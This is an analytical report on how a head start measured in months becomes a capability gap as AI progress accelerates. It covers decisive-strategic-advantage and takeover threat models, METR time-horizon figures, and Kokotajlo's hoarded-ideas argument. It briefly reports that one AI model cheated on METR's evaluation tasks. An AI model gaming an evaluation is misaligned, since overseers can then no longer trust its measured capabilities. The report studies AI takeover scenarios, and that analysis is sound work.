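# How a head start of months becomes a capability gap when AI progress accelerates

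## The claim and the quantities it involves

Companies and countries that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are rarely level with one another, and people usually state the gap in time, saying for example that a rival is "six months behind". The difference in capability after six months depends on how fast AI is improving. A six-month lead means a slightly better product when progress is slow, but if progress is very fast, it could mean the difference between a useful assistant and a system that outperforms every human scientist. Forecasters, economists and security analysts disagree about how a lead in months translates into a lead in capability once AI progress speeds up.

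In this report, the leader is the party with the most capable AI, and the follower is the party behind it. Either may be a company, a country, a bloc of countries or an AI system. The main reason to expect AI progress to accelerate is that AI can do AI research. A system that writes code and runs experiments well shortens the time needed to develop its successor, which does the same for the next system. If this loop can run on better software alone, without more chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts.

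### The strong claim and its critics

The strong form of the claim is that once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, any actor with even a small lead can turn it into one that nobody can overcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and reconstructs it from its proponents' public statements. As long as humans do the research, human ability limits the pace. When AI systems take over most or all of the work, the pace depends on how good the best available systems are at research. AI may even ease chip shortages by speeding up chip design and production. The party with better systems then progresses faster, which gives it still better systems, and its rivals fall behind at an increasing rate. Meanwhile, it can use the same systems for weapons research, including work on cyberattacks that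 disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences and drone swarms. Proponents expect the leader to end up able to neutralise its opponents quickly and with little loss to itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote his 2014 definition: technological and other advantages sufficient for their holder "to achieve complete world domination". Whether a given level of capability is sufficient depends on what the other side has. A technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient now, as the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out. Katzke and Futerman (2025) add in *The Manhattan Trap* that, against a nuclear power, the leader's AI would have to undermine the rival's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

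Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the claim in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. If there is a rapid intelligence explosion, he thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because those months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He expects a century of military technology in less than a decade. At that rate, each year of lead equals more than ten years of progress at the old pace. He also writes that "Every month of lead will matter for safety too". A leader needs spare time to slow down and check its systems, which a two-month lead does not provide, and this would be true even if the capability gap never grew.

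AI companies have made similar claims. Amadori and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage. They also cite a pitch deck in which Anthropic wrote that the companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

A more modest version of the claim holds even if the lead stays the same length. Scott Alexander, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, describes it in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, openly released AI stays a year or two behind the leading companies, as it was when he wrote, but the intelligence explosion also takes only a year or two. When the leading companies' systems pass the human level, the open ones are therefore only somewhat better than the best systems from before the explosion, and they cannot serve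 as a check on anything.

The critics attack different links in the chain. Some expect no explosion. Amadori and colleagues count among these the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who think human-level AI is years or decades away. The AI researcher Paul Christiano put a conditional view in the discussion under KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Short of that, he saw little reason to think AI exceptional. (Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could suffice, an argument he later corrected.)

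Other critics think a lead will not last long enough to matter. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) calls the opposite belief the "Durable Lead Assumption" and argues that rivals erase advantages in AI within months. An article in Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, describes AI knowledge as "leaky" because competitors rapidly copy it or distil it, which means training their own model on the outputs of a better one. Even Aschenbrenner expects China to steal the key algorithms and match American capabilities unless the American laboratories tighten their security.

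The leader would still have to turn its lead in capability into power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of a race to human-level AI could completely dominate the losers. Katzke and Futerman note that if AI spread through economies gradually, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

People can easily talk past one another on this question. Abiri's evidence comes from years when humans did nearly all the research, while the dominance doctrine is about what happens after they stop. The word "lead" can also mean several things.

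### Lead, gap and catch-up time

The calendar lead is the number of months since the leader was at the follower's present level. The capability gap is the difference between their capability levels at one moment, on a stated scale. Catch-up time is the number of months the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped improving today.

Suppose a leader and a follower both gain 2 points a month on a capability index, and the follower reaches each level six months after the leader. This six-month calendar lead amounts to a capability gap of 12 points. Some years later, both gain 8 points a month and the follower has cut its delay to three months. The calendar lead has halved, but the capability gap has doubled to 24 points. Whether the follower is catching up therefore depends on whether the lead is measured in months or in points.

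Catch-up time depends on a different quantity, the follower's speed after the leader stops. If the follower can sustain 8 points a month through its own research, it catches up with the halted leader in three months. If half of that pace came from the leader's newest results, and the leader produces no more of them after it stops, the follower needs six months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of two countries pausing AI development, calculates these quantities separately and shows how far they can diverge. In the baseline case, the follower trails by six months and needs 12 months to catch a leader that halts. A follower that also trails by six months, but has as much computing power as the leader and relies only on its own research, needs 4.4 months. If both countries in the baseline case pause for two years but keep installing chips, the gap stays the same. Catch-up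 time falls from 12 months to 5.74, because a follower that secretly resumed work would have far more computing power. The calendar lead, taken literally, grows from six months to 30, because by the end of the pause 30 months have passed since the leader was at the follower's level. These results depend on assumed inputs, several of them from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are not estimates of how far apart the United States and China actually are. But they do show that no one of these quantities can be used in place of the others.

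### Choosing a scale

The size of a capability gap, and sometimes whether it is growing, depends on the scale used to measure it. One measure with no upper limit is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete on its own. If the leader manages eight-hour tasks and the follower four-hour tasks, the difference is four hours and the ratio is two. If both then improve fourfold, to 32 and 16 hours, the difference grows to 16 hours but the ratio is still two. Equal steps on a logarithmic index represent equal factors, so on an index that rises by one point per doubling, the leader stays one point ahead.

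The doubling time of such a measure is the time it takes to double. Growth is exponential if the doubling time is constant, and faster than exponential if the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Adherents of the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues present them, expect "exponentially compounding progress" and conclude that any gap could only grow. If the leader and follower double at the same constant rate, the difference between them grows but the ratio stays the same. For the ratio to grow too, growth must be faster than exponential or the follower must double more slowly than the leader.

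Gan's index runs from 0, where an AI model automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where a model surpasses human scientists in every domain. The index is logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the productivity of AI research by the same factor, and the whole range multiplies it by ten. At full speed the leader takes 18 months to cover that range, about 15 for the first half and 3 for the second. A six-month lead at the start equals 0.058 on the index, which means the leader's AI makes research about 14 percent more productive than the follower's does. By the same equation, the leader covers about 0.7 in its final six months. If the follower were still six months behind at that point, its AI would make research about one fifth as productive as the leader's would.

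Tests with a maximum score can mislead in the other direction. Say the leader scores 90 out of 100 and the follower 80, and later they score 99 and 96. The gap has shrunk from 10 points to 3, but the follower used to make twice as many mistakes as the leader and now makes four times as many. Comparing mistakes is probably more useful for anyone who wants to leave a system to work unsupervised, since a single mistake may spoil the job.

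Abiri's figures, taken from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, compare the best American model with the best Chinese one. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American lead fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and from 24.3 to 1.6 points on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Abiri reads this as real convergence. With a gap of 0.3 points, one model could make twice as many errors as the other only if the leader scored 99.7, so the two models very likely did make almost the same number of errors on MMLU. But the exam cannot measure abilities beyond its hardest questions, and two models that score near the top may differ a great deal there.

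Abiri's other figure avoids the ceiling. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models and ratings have no maximum, the American lead shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. That is better evidence that the models had converged, at least in what ordinary users can notice. (The percentages themselves mean little, since the zero point of such ratings is arbitrary. The direction is what counts.)

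### Shared and private progress

Whether a follower keeps up depends a good deal on who can use each advance. Shared progress consists of advances that all parties can use, such as a published method or an openly released model, while private progress consists of those that only their discoverer can use, such as a training technique that a company keeps to itself. Abiri lists leaks, security breaches and researchers who change employers among the ways private knowledge gets out. KatjaGrace, in the same 2014 discussion, drew attention to the period before an AI project produces most of its own improvement. Its improvement then comes mainly from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

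Diffusion is the passage of knowledge from leader to follower, and the diffusion rate is the share of the capability gap that it closes each month. Gan's baseline rate is 10.6 percent. If the gap were 100 points, the follower would gain 10.6 points in a month without doing any research of its own, and it would gain more if the gap were wider. Gan derived the rate from an assumed lead and an assumed catch-up time rather than measuring it.

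Diffusion of the leader's advances to followers works against the feedback loop central to the dominance doctrine. If a follower learns nothing from the leader but repeats its progress at the same pace, it stays the same number of months behind, and the capability gap widens as progress accelerates. With enough diffusion, the capability gap may stop widening. The lead in months must then shrink, because the leader now takes less time to make the same amount of progress. A leader whose private advances feed mainly its own research could increase both its lead in months and the capability gap. The question is therefore whether the lead in months, the capability gap, or neither stays fixed when progress speeds up.

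## How a fixed lead in months turns into a gap under different kinds of progress

Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path exactly, L months later, and gains nothing by copying the leader. Then the calendar lead and the catch-up time both stay at L months, and only the capability gap can change.

Let C(t) be the leader's capability at time t. The follower is where the leader was L months earlier, at C(t − L), so the gap is C(t) − C(t − L). This is the progress the leader has made in the last L months, which equals its average speed over those months times L. If the leader's speed has not changed much in that time, multiplying its current speed by L gives nearly the same answer.

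A follower that trails by a fixed L months always progresses at the speed the leader had L months ago. The difference between them (leader minus follower) therefore grows whenever the leader is progressing faster than it was L months ago, and shrinks whenever it is progressing more slowly. How much it grows depends on how progress speeds up over time. The ratio between them (leader divided by follower) can move in the opposite direction.

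### Linear and exponential progress

If progress is linear, the leader gains the same amount every month, so the difference between leader and follower stays constant at that amount times the lead in months, L. The ratio of their capabilities, however, falls towards 1. A leader that is always 12 points ahead has twice the follower's score when the scores are 24 and 12, but only about 1.1 times the follower's score when they are 120 and 108.

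If a rival stays L months behind a leader whose progress speeds up, the capability gap between them grows for L months, until it has increased by the same factor as the leader's speed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in 2026. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on Anthropic's own capability index, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If a rival stayed six months behind a leader that sped up by that factor, the gap in points would grow for six months and then hold at 1.9 times its old size.

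Under exponential growth with a doubling time of d months, the leader's capability has doubled L/d times since it was at the follower's level. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is therefore 2^(L/d), and it stays constant as long as the doubling time does. A lead of one doubling time gives a ratio of 2, and a lead of two gives a ratio of 4. The difference in capability doubles every d months.

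Multiplying the current speed by L overstates the gap here if the lead is long compared with the doubling time. Say capability doubles every three months and the lead is six months. The multiplication gives a gap of 1.4 times the leader's present capability, which is impossible because the gap cannot be larger than that capability. The true gap is three quarters of the leader's capability, because six months ago the leader was moving at only a quarter of its present speed.

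The formula also converts a capability ratio into a lead in time. A follower with half the leader's capability is one doubling time behind, which is a year if capability doubles every year and three months if it doubles every three months.

### Hyperbolic progress

In the online reading group on Bostrom's book, KatjaGrace asked why people expect intelligence to explode when they expect invested money to grow exponentially at a steady rate. One possible answer is that doubling the size of a fund does not in itself raise its percentage return, whereas an AI system that has become twice as good at AI research might well raise the percentage by which AI improves each month.

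If that percentage rises in direct proportion to capability, growth is hyperbolic. The formula is C(t) = A/(T − t), where A sets the scale and T is the date at which the formula gives infinity. Capability doubles each time the remaining time halves. Twelve months before T, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that takes three, and so on. (Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same curve to national economies.)

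The follower reaches its own infinite date L months after the leader, so its capability is A/(T − t + L). The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is 1 + L/(T − t), which now depends on the date as well as on the lead. With a six-month lead, the ratio is 1.5 a year before T, 2 six months before T and 7 one month before T.

The table below compares a leader and a follower six months behind it under the three kinds of growth. In each case the leader starts at 1 and reaches 2 after a year. For the hyperbolic curve, this puts T at month 24.

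| Month | Linear: leader / follower | Ratio | Exponential: leader / follower | Ratio | Hyperbolic: leader / follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 / 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 / 1.41 | 1.41 | 2.0 / 1.33 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 2.5 / 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.83 / 2.0 | 1.41 | 4.0 / 2.0 | 2 |
| 23 | 2.92 / 2.42 | 1.21 | 3.78 / 2.67 | 1.41 | 24 / 3.43 | 7 |

After a year, the three gaps are so similar that nobody could use them to identify the kind of growth, given how noisy measurements of AI capability are. Eleven months later, with the lead still at six months, the hyperbolic leader is seven times as capable as its follower, while the linear leader is only 1.2 times as capable.

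No real process reaches T. If the first doubling takes six months, the eleventh takes about four hours and the twenty-first 15 seconds. Training a model or running an experiment takes longer than that, and the supply of chips and electricity is finite. So a hyperbola can describe real progress only for a while, and at some point the doubling time must stop shrinking.

Suppose the doubling time stops shrinking at one month. Growth from then on is at best exponential, and the ratio for a six-month lead eventually settles at 2^6, or 64. When the acceleration ends, the ratio is only about 5, because the leader progressed more slowly for most of the previous six months. It takes another six months to reach 64. A leader's advantage can therefore keep growing after the acceleration ends, for a period equal to the lead.

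### A rise that levels off

Progress may also climb from one plateau to a higher one, for instance if AI systems that improve AI software run out of improvements that work on the available chips. The gap opens when the leader starts to climb, and it is widest when the last L months include the steepest stretch. After the leader levels off, the follower keeps climbing and reaches the same plateau L months later, which closes the gap.

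Suppose the leader and the follower each climb 100 points at an even pace over D months, and the follower starts L months later, where L is six. If D is 24, the leader climbs a quarter of the way in six months, so the gap never exceeds 25 points. If D is 2, the leader finishes four months (L − D) before the follower starts, and the gap is the full 100 points for those four months. There is some gap for L + D months in all, or eight months for the short climb and 30 for the long one, so the short climb gives the leader a much bigger advantage but much less time to use it.

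On a smooth, symmetrical S-curve, the difference peaks L/2 months after the leader passes the midpoint. On the logistic curve, the usual mathematical form of an S-curve, growth is almost exponential at first and then slows, so the ratio is highest at the very beginning and falls from then on, even while the difference is still growing. Someone who compares ratios would conclude that the follower had been catching up all along.

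### METR's time horizons as a worked example

METR's best-known measure of AI capability is the length of the tasks that a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of results that METR updates from time to time, explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve passes 50 percent is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon is one that METR would expect to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours. (The model itself usually finishes several times faster.)

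For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic one, so 2^(L/d) is the natural formula to use. In January 2026 METR released new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks, up from 170. By these estimates, the best models' horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026).

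If horizons double every 196 days, a six-month lead (about 183 days) is 0.93 doublings, so the leader's horizon is 1.9 times the follower's. The ratio is 2.6 if the doubling time is 131 days and 4.2 if it is 89 days. METR does not publish these ratios, which are calculated from its doubling times. If the leader can do 12-hour tasks, the follower can do tasks of about 6.3 hours at the slowest of these rates and 2.9 hours at the fastest.

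On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data file as of October 2026, puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, almost the same as in January.

In November METR published a further report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the news outlet The Information, as cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Both figures are second-hand, and Faisal gives no margin of error for the doubling time.

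| Basis of the trend | Doubling time | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 (January 2026) | 196 days | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Since 2023 (January 2026) | 131 days | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.9 |
| Since 2023 (after the correction) | 129 days | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| Since 2024 (January 2026) | 89 days | 2.0 | 4.2 | 17 |
| November 2026, second-hand | 3.6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |

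The choice of trend matters more for longer leads. The slowest and fastest trends give gaps of 1.4 and 2.0 for a three-month lead, and 3.6 and 17 for a twelve-month lead.

Some of this spread comes from the measurement. METR's 95 percent interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days in the January figures, so a six-month lead could mean a ratio anywhere from 2.2 to 3.3. The choice of tasks also affects the result. Using its old tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days for the same period, which gives a ratio of about 2.2, compared with 2.6 for the new tasks. METR published no interval for the trend since 2024, the fastest in the table.

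Comparing two actual models is even riskier. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, with a time horizon of about three hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, with one of 12. A company whose best model in February 2026 was as good as GPT-5 was therefore six months behind, and its time horizon was shorter by a factor of about 4. But METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so even if GPT-5's figure were exact, the factor could be anything from 1.7 to 22. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration may be a statistical artefact.

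METR has too few hard tasks to measure long horizons reliably. To locate a model's horizon, it needs tasks that the model fails, but only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR measured the human time for only 5, and the other 26 times are estimates.

Cheating makes the longest horizons even harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks, and METR calculated a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust. The second is about 24 times the first, or 4.6 doublings, so at 129 days per doubling, the scoring rule alone could shift a model's place on the trend by more than 19 months.

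The ratios in the table are more reliable than the horizons of single models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times, as large as the spread between individual people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor cancels out when we divide the leader's horizon by the follower's, and a 10 percent change in a doubling time of 131 days moves the six-month ratio only to 2.4 or 2.9. ErnestScribbler could not rule out from the public data that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, in which case the doubling time itself could be wrong.

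It is less clear how large a difference in ability a factor of 2.6 represents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each multiplication of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. A six-month lead among models with short horizons may thus have been a smaller difference in ability than the same ratio of horizons is now. Part of the fast growth since 2023 may also have come from models crossing this easier range, given that METR's January estimate for GPT-4 was under 4 minutes.

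Whether progress is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI capability, correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. That horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds four times out of five. (METR says the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.) If the index rises by the same number of points each year, the horizon therefore grows exponentially. At a doubling time of 131 days, a six-month lead is about seven index points both this year and next, but the same lead measured in hours of task length keeps growing.

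Naam's main objection is that, in real work inside companies, AI completes much shorter tasks than the benchmark trend would suggest. At 80 percent success, he estimates task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times shorter than the trend implies. A constant factor like this would cancel out of the ratio, as the error in human times does. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that lasts, a six-month lead gives less of an advantage in real AI research than the table suggests. However, this evidence covers only four months at one company, and research work is what is supposed to drive an acceleration.

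### Takeoff length and the lag between projects

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains an early version of the argument about a rise that levels off. In KatjaGrace's summary of the chapter, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if it is far enough ahead of other projects in capability, and a faster takeoff widens that gap. In some historical examples, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A takeoff of days or weeks would end before a rival that far behind began its own.

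If the leader is six months ahead and the takeoff lasts one month, the leader finishes its takeoff five months before the follower starts, and has the full gap for those five months. With a lead of three years and a takeoff of one year, it has the full gap for two years. If the takeoff lasts ten years at an even pace and the lead is six months, the leader is never more than a twentieth of the total rise ahead.

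Bostrom did not think the leader had to finish before the second project started. If takeoff accelerates, according to the same summary, a project that starts just behind the leader might still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. This can be checked with numbers. Let takeoff multiply capability by 1,000 over two years, with a follower six months behind, so that the takeoff is four times as long as the lag. The leader's advantage at the moment it finishes depends on the path it took:

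- If the rise is linear, the follower has reached about 750 times the starting level, and the ratio is 1.3.
- If the rise is exponential, the follower has reached about 178 times the starting level, and the ratio is 5.6.
- If the rise is hyperbolic, the follower has reached only 4 times the starting level, and the ratio is about 250.

The figure of 250 is too high for any real takeoff, because the leader's last doubling on that curve takes less than a day. If no doubling can take less than a month, the same two-year takeoff ends with a ratio of 64, which is still more than ten times the ratio under exponential progress.

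Bostrom's second point therefore holds up, and it limits the first. Comparing the length of the takeoff with the lag gives a clear answer only when the takeoff is shorter. When it is longer, the result depends on how much of the rise falls within the leader's last L months, which a forecast of the takeoff's total length doesn't include. A two-year takeoff could leave the follower a quarter less capable than the leader, or with only 1/64 of the leader's capability.

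All of these results assume a fixed lag, but the lag could change. A commenter in the reading group took Bostrom to argue that even a rival with access to the leader's code would need months to change its approach. The commenter doubted this, since the rival could run the code as soon as it noticed the leader doing so. Another participant replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology would not win, and that the code might be specific to the leader's computers. The disagreement matters because, if the rise is even over a two-month takeoff, cutting the lag from six months to one would turn a full gap that lasts four months into one that never exceeds half of the rise.

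## Why the lead in months shrinks when progress is shared

A follower that only repeats the leader's path stays the same number of months behind at any pace. Real followers also read the same papers as the leader and use the same openly released models. When this shared progress speeds up, both advance faster, and the lead in months shrinks even if the follower never narrows the capability gap. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo worked this out while correcting one of his own arguments.

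### The argument from hoarded ideas

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to the common objection that no single project could come to dominate during a soft takeoff, because it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. By a soft takeoff, Kokotajlo meant Paul Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, with growth spread over many projects.

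Kokotajlo replied with a toy model:

1. Each project discovers ideas at its own rate, and either publishes an idea or hoards it.
2. A project can use every published idea plus the ideas in its own hoard. The project that can use the most ideas is therefore the one with the largest hoard.
3. The leader adds to its hoard slightly faster than its rivals add to theirs, while everyone gains equally from what anyone publishes. The gap widens.
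4. Ideas help projects to find more ideas, so the project that can use the most of them also works fastest, and the gap widens faster still.

Suppose the leader finds 12 ideas a year, ten rivals find 10 each, and everyone publishes half. The public pool then grows by 56 ideas a year. The leader gains those 56 plus the 6 it kept private, or 62 in all, while each rival gains 61. The leader makes only about a ninth of all discoveries, but it still pulls ahead by one idea a year because it keeps more ideas private than any single rival does.

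To argue that such a lead could bring dominance, Kokotajlo converted it into years of progress at the industrial-era pace. He thought a 30-year lead would have been enough in the industrial era, so 0.3 to 3 years should be enough in a world that changes ten to a hundred times faster. He considered leads of about a year normal in technology. In his sketch of a takeoff, the leading project starts one year ahead, and spying, sales and leaks cut this to six months. By then, he wrote, six months are worth 15 to 150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. (At ten to a hundred times that pace they would be worth 5 to 50 years, so his figures imply a speed-up of 30 to 300 times.) He put the chance that a single AI project or AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future at 30 percent or more.

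### The mistake

Kokotajlo identified the flaw in his own post in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), where DSA means decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead in hoarded ideas with a lead in clock time. His model shows that the lead in ideas grows, but his conversion into industrial-era years depends on a lead in clock time, which he had assumed would hold up too.

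A project that is one year ahead when takeoff begins has a lead equal to the ideas found in a year at the old pace. Once everyone finds ideas ten times as fast, a rival can find that many in little more than a month. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need ten times as many unshared ideas as it started with.

How much this hurts the leader depends on how much of the progress is public. Kokotajlo compares projects that keep all their progress private to two identical cars that accelerate down the ramp to a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. At an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, for example, the car in front is 13.5 metres ahead when the other sets off and 76.5 metres ahead seven seconds later. The lead in time stays fixed because a project's speed in this model depends only on the ideas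 it can use, so a follower with a thousand ideas works exactly as fast as the leader did when it had a thousand.

He then supposes that the leader discovers only 10 percent of its new ideas in-house and that 90 percent are public. Now 90 percent of the leading car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars still grows a little, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

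Kokotajlo had earlier listed factors that might shorten or lengthen a lead. Leaks and spies would shorten it, and so would the income a project loses if it refuses to sell its innovations. A leading project could lengthen it by attracting talent and investors or by lobbying for rules that hold back competitors. He had judged that the lead was, if anything, more likely to lengthen. The correction added a large factor that shortens the lead, a general speed-up, which has this effect even if no one steals or sells the leader's innovations.

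### A tenfold speed-up in numbers

Suppose the leader is 300 ideas ahead of the follower and gains 100 a year, of which 90 are public and 10 are its own. The follower gains only the 90 public ones, so it needs 300/90, or about 3.3 years, to have as many ideas as the leader has now.

Suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, the follower gains 90, and the leader is 300 ideas ahead. The follower needs 3.3 years to gain 300 ideas, so the lead is 3.3 years. If all research then speeds up tenfold, the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year and the follower 900. After a year the gap has grown to 400 ideas, but the follower now needs only 400/900 of a year to gain that many, so the lead has shrunk to 0.44 years, or a little over five months.

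The whole loss comes at the moment of the speed-up, when the value of 300 ideas falls from 3.3 years to four months. The lead then recovers at about 1.3 months a year, the same rate at which it grew before. If the pace of progress then stayed constant, the leader would need 27 years to regain its old lead.

These figures favour the leader because the follower is assumed to have no private ideas. If the follower found as many private ideas as the leader, the gap would stay at 300 and the lead would be 0.3 years. The table uses the same starting gap and tenfold speed-up but varies how much of the leader's progress is shared. The follower still gains only the shared part.

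| Shared part of the leader's progress | Gap after one year | Lead before the speed-up | Lead one year later | Time to regain the old lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 ideas | 3.0 years | 0.30 years | never |
| 90% | 400 ideas | 3.3 years | 0.44 years | 27 years |
| 70% | 600 ideas | 4.3 years | 0.86 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 800 ideas | 6.0 years | 1.6 years | 5.4 years |

Even if the leader keeps half of its progress to itself, its lead a year later is only about a quarter of what it was.

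Kokotajlo's clock-time lead is the time until the follower has as many ideas as the leader has today, with everyone still working. Catch-up time differs slightly, because a leader that stops working also stops adding to the public pool of ideas. The clock-time lead is forward-looking, while the calendar lead is backward-looking. scaling01 draws the same distinction for American and Chinese models in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

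The calendar lead reacts to a speed-up with a delay. With 90 percent of progress shared, the lead is three years when the speed-up begins, because the leader gained its last 300 ideas at 100 a year. Four months later, the lead is only four months. The gap has grown from 300 ideas to 333 in that time, but anyone tracking only the calendar lead would conclude that the follower had almost caught up. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* reports that openly released models have taken half as long to catch up with each generation of closed ones, but this alone doesn't show that the capability gap is shrinking.

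### Whether months or ideas decide the outcome

Kokotajlo holds that the lead needed for dominance shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. If the leader's actual lead shrinks by the same factor, the leader is no further from dominance than before. In the discussion under his review, he said the correction revealed a strong automatic force against a decisive strategic advantage whenever many parties contribute to a takeoff, which overstates what follows from his assumptions.

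In the example, the follower gains 90 ideas a year at the old pace, so the required lead of 30 years equals 2,700 ideas. At ten times the pace, the required lead falls to three years, but the follower gains 900 ideas a year, so the requirement is still 2,700 ideas. The leader is 300 ideas ahead both just before and just after the speed-up. If the speed-up is purely shared, the leader will still be 300 ideas ahead a year later.

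One commenter asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his model "a bit janky". He agreed that a better model would probably tie dominance to the lead in ideas. He added that it would be striking confirmation if historical data showed that the years of lead needed for dominance had fallen in proportion to the rise in ideas per year. He had no such data, so the proportional rule remains a conjecture.

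If the rule holds, Kokotajlo is right that holding a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as growing a three-year lead into a 30-year one was in the twentieth century. In the example, each takes 2,400 more private ideas. But a leader whose research has sped up also produces private ideas faster. Producing that many would take 240 years at the old rate of 10 a year, 24 years at ten times that rate, and 2.4 years at a hundred times, the top of Kokotajlo's range. So the correction defeats the original argument much more clearly at the slow end of his range than at the fast end. The gap depends on how much private progress the leader makes during the takeoff, which is its rate of private progress multiplied by the length of the takeoff.

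Kokotajlo still guessed that a corporation could probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. If the corporation started 300 ideas ahead and hoarded all of its research, it would need eight years to extend its lead to 2,700 ideas at ten times the old pace, and less than ten months at a hundred times. For his guess to hold, research would have to speed up well over tenfold or keep accelerating, or the corporation would have to start with a larger lead.

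A fixed number of ideas is a sensible threshold only if an extra idea is worth as much late in the takeoff as early on. Suppose the leader has 1,300 ideas and the follower 1,000, and both gain another 10,000 from the public pool. The leader's edge in ideas falls from 30 percent to less than 3 percent. If power depends on that percentage, a shared speed-up shrinks the advantage. But if each idea raises capability by 0.1 percent, 300 extra ideas make the leader 1.35 times as capable as the follower, however many ideas they share.

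*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, points out that an improvement that benefits both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in computing power unchanged. A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings. If capability, measured as the computing power that would produce it with unchanged methods, doubles every six months, a tenfold gap equals a lead of 20 months. If shared progress cuts the doubling time to three months, the gap is still tenfold but the lead is only 10 months.

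### Later ideas may be harder to find

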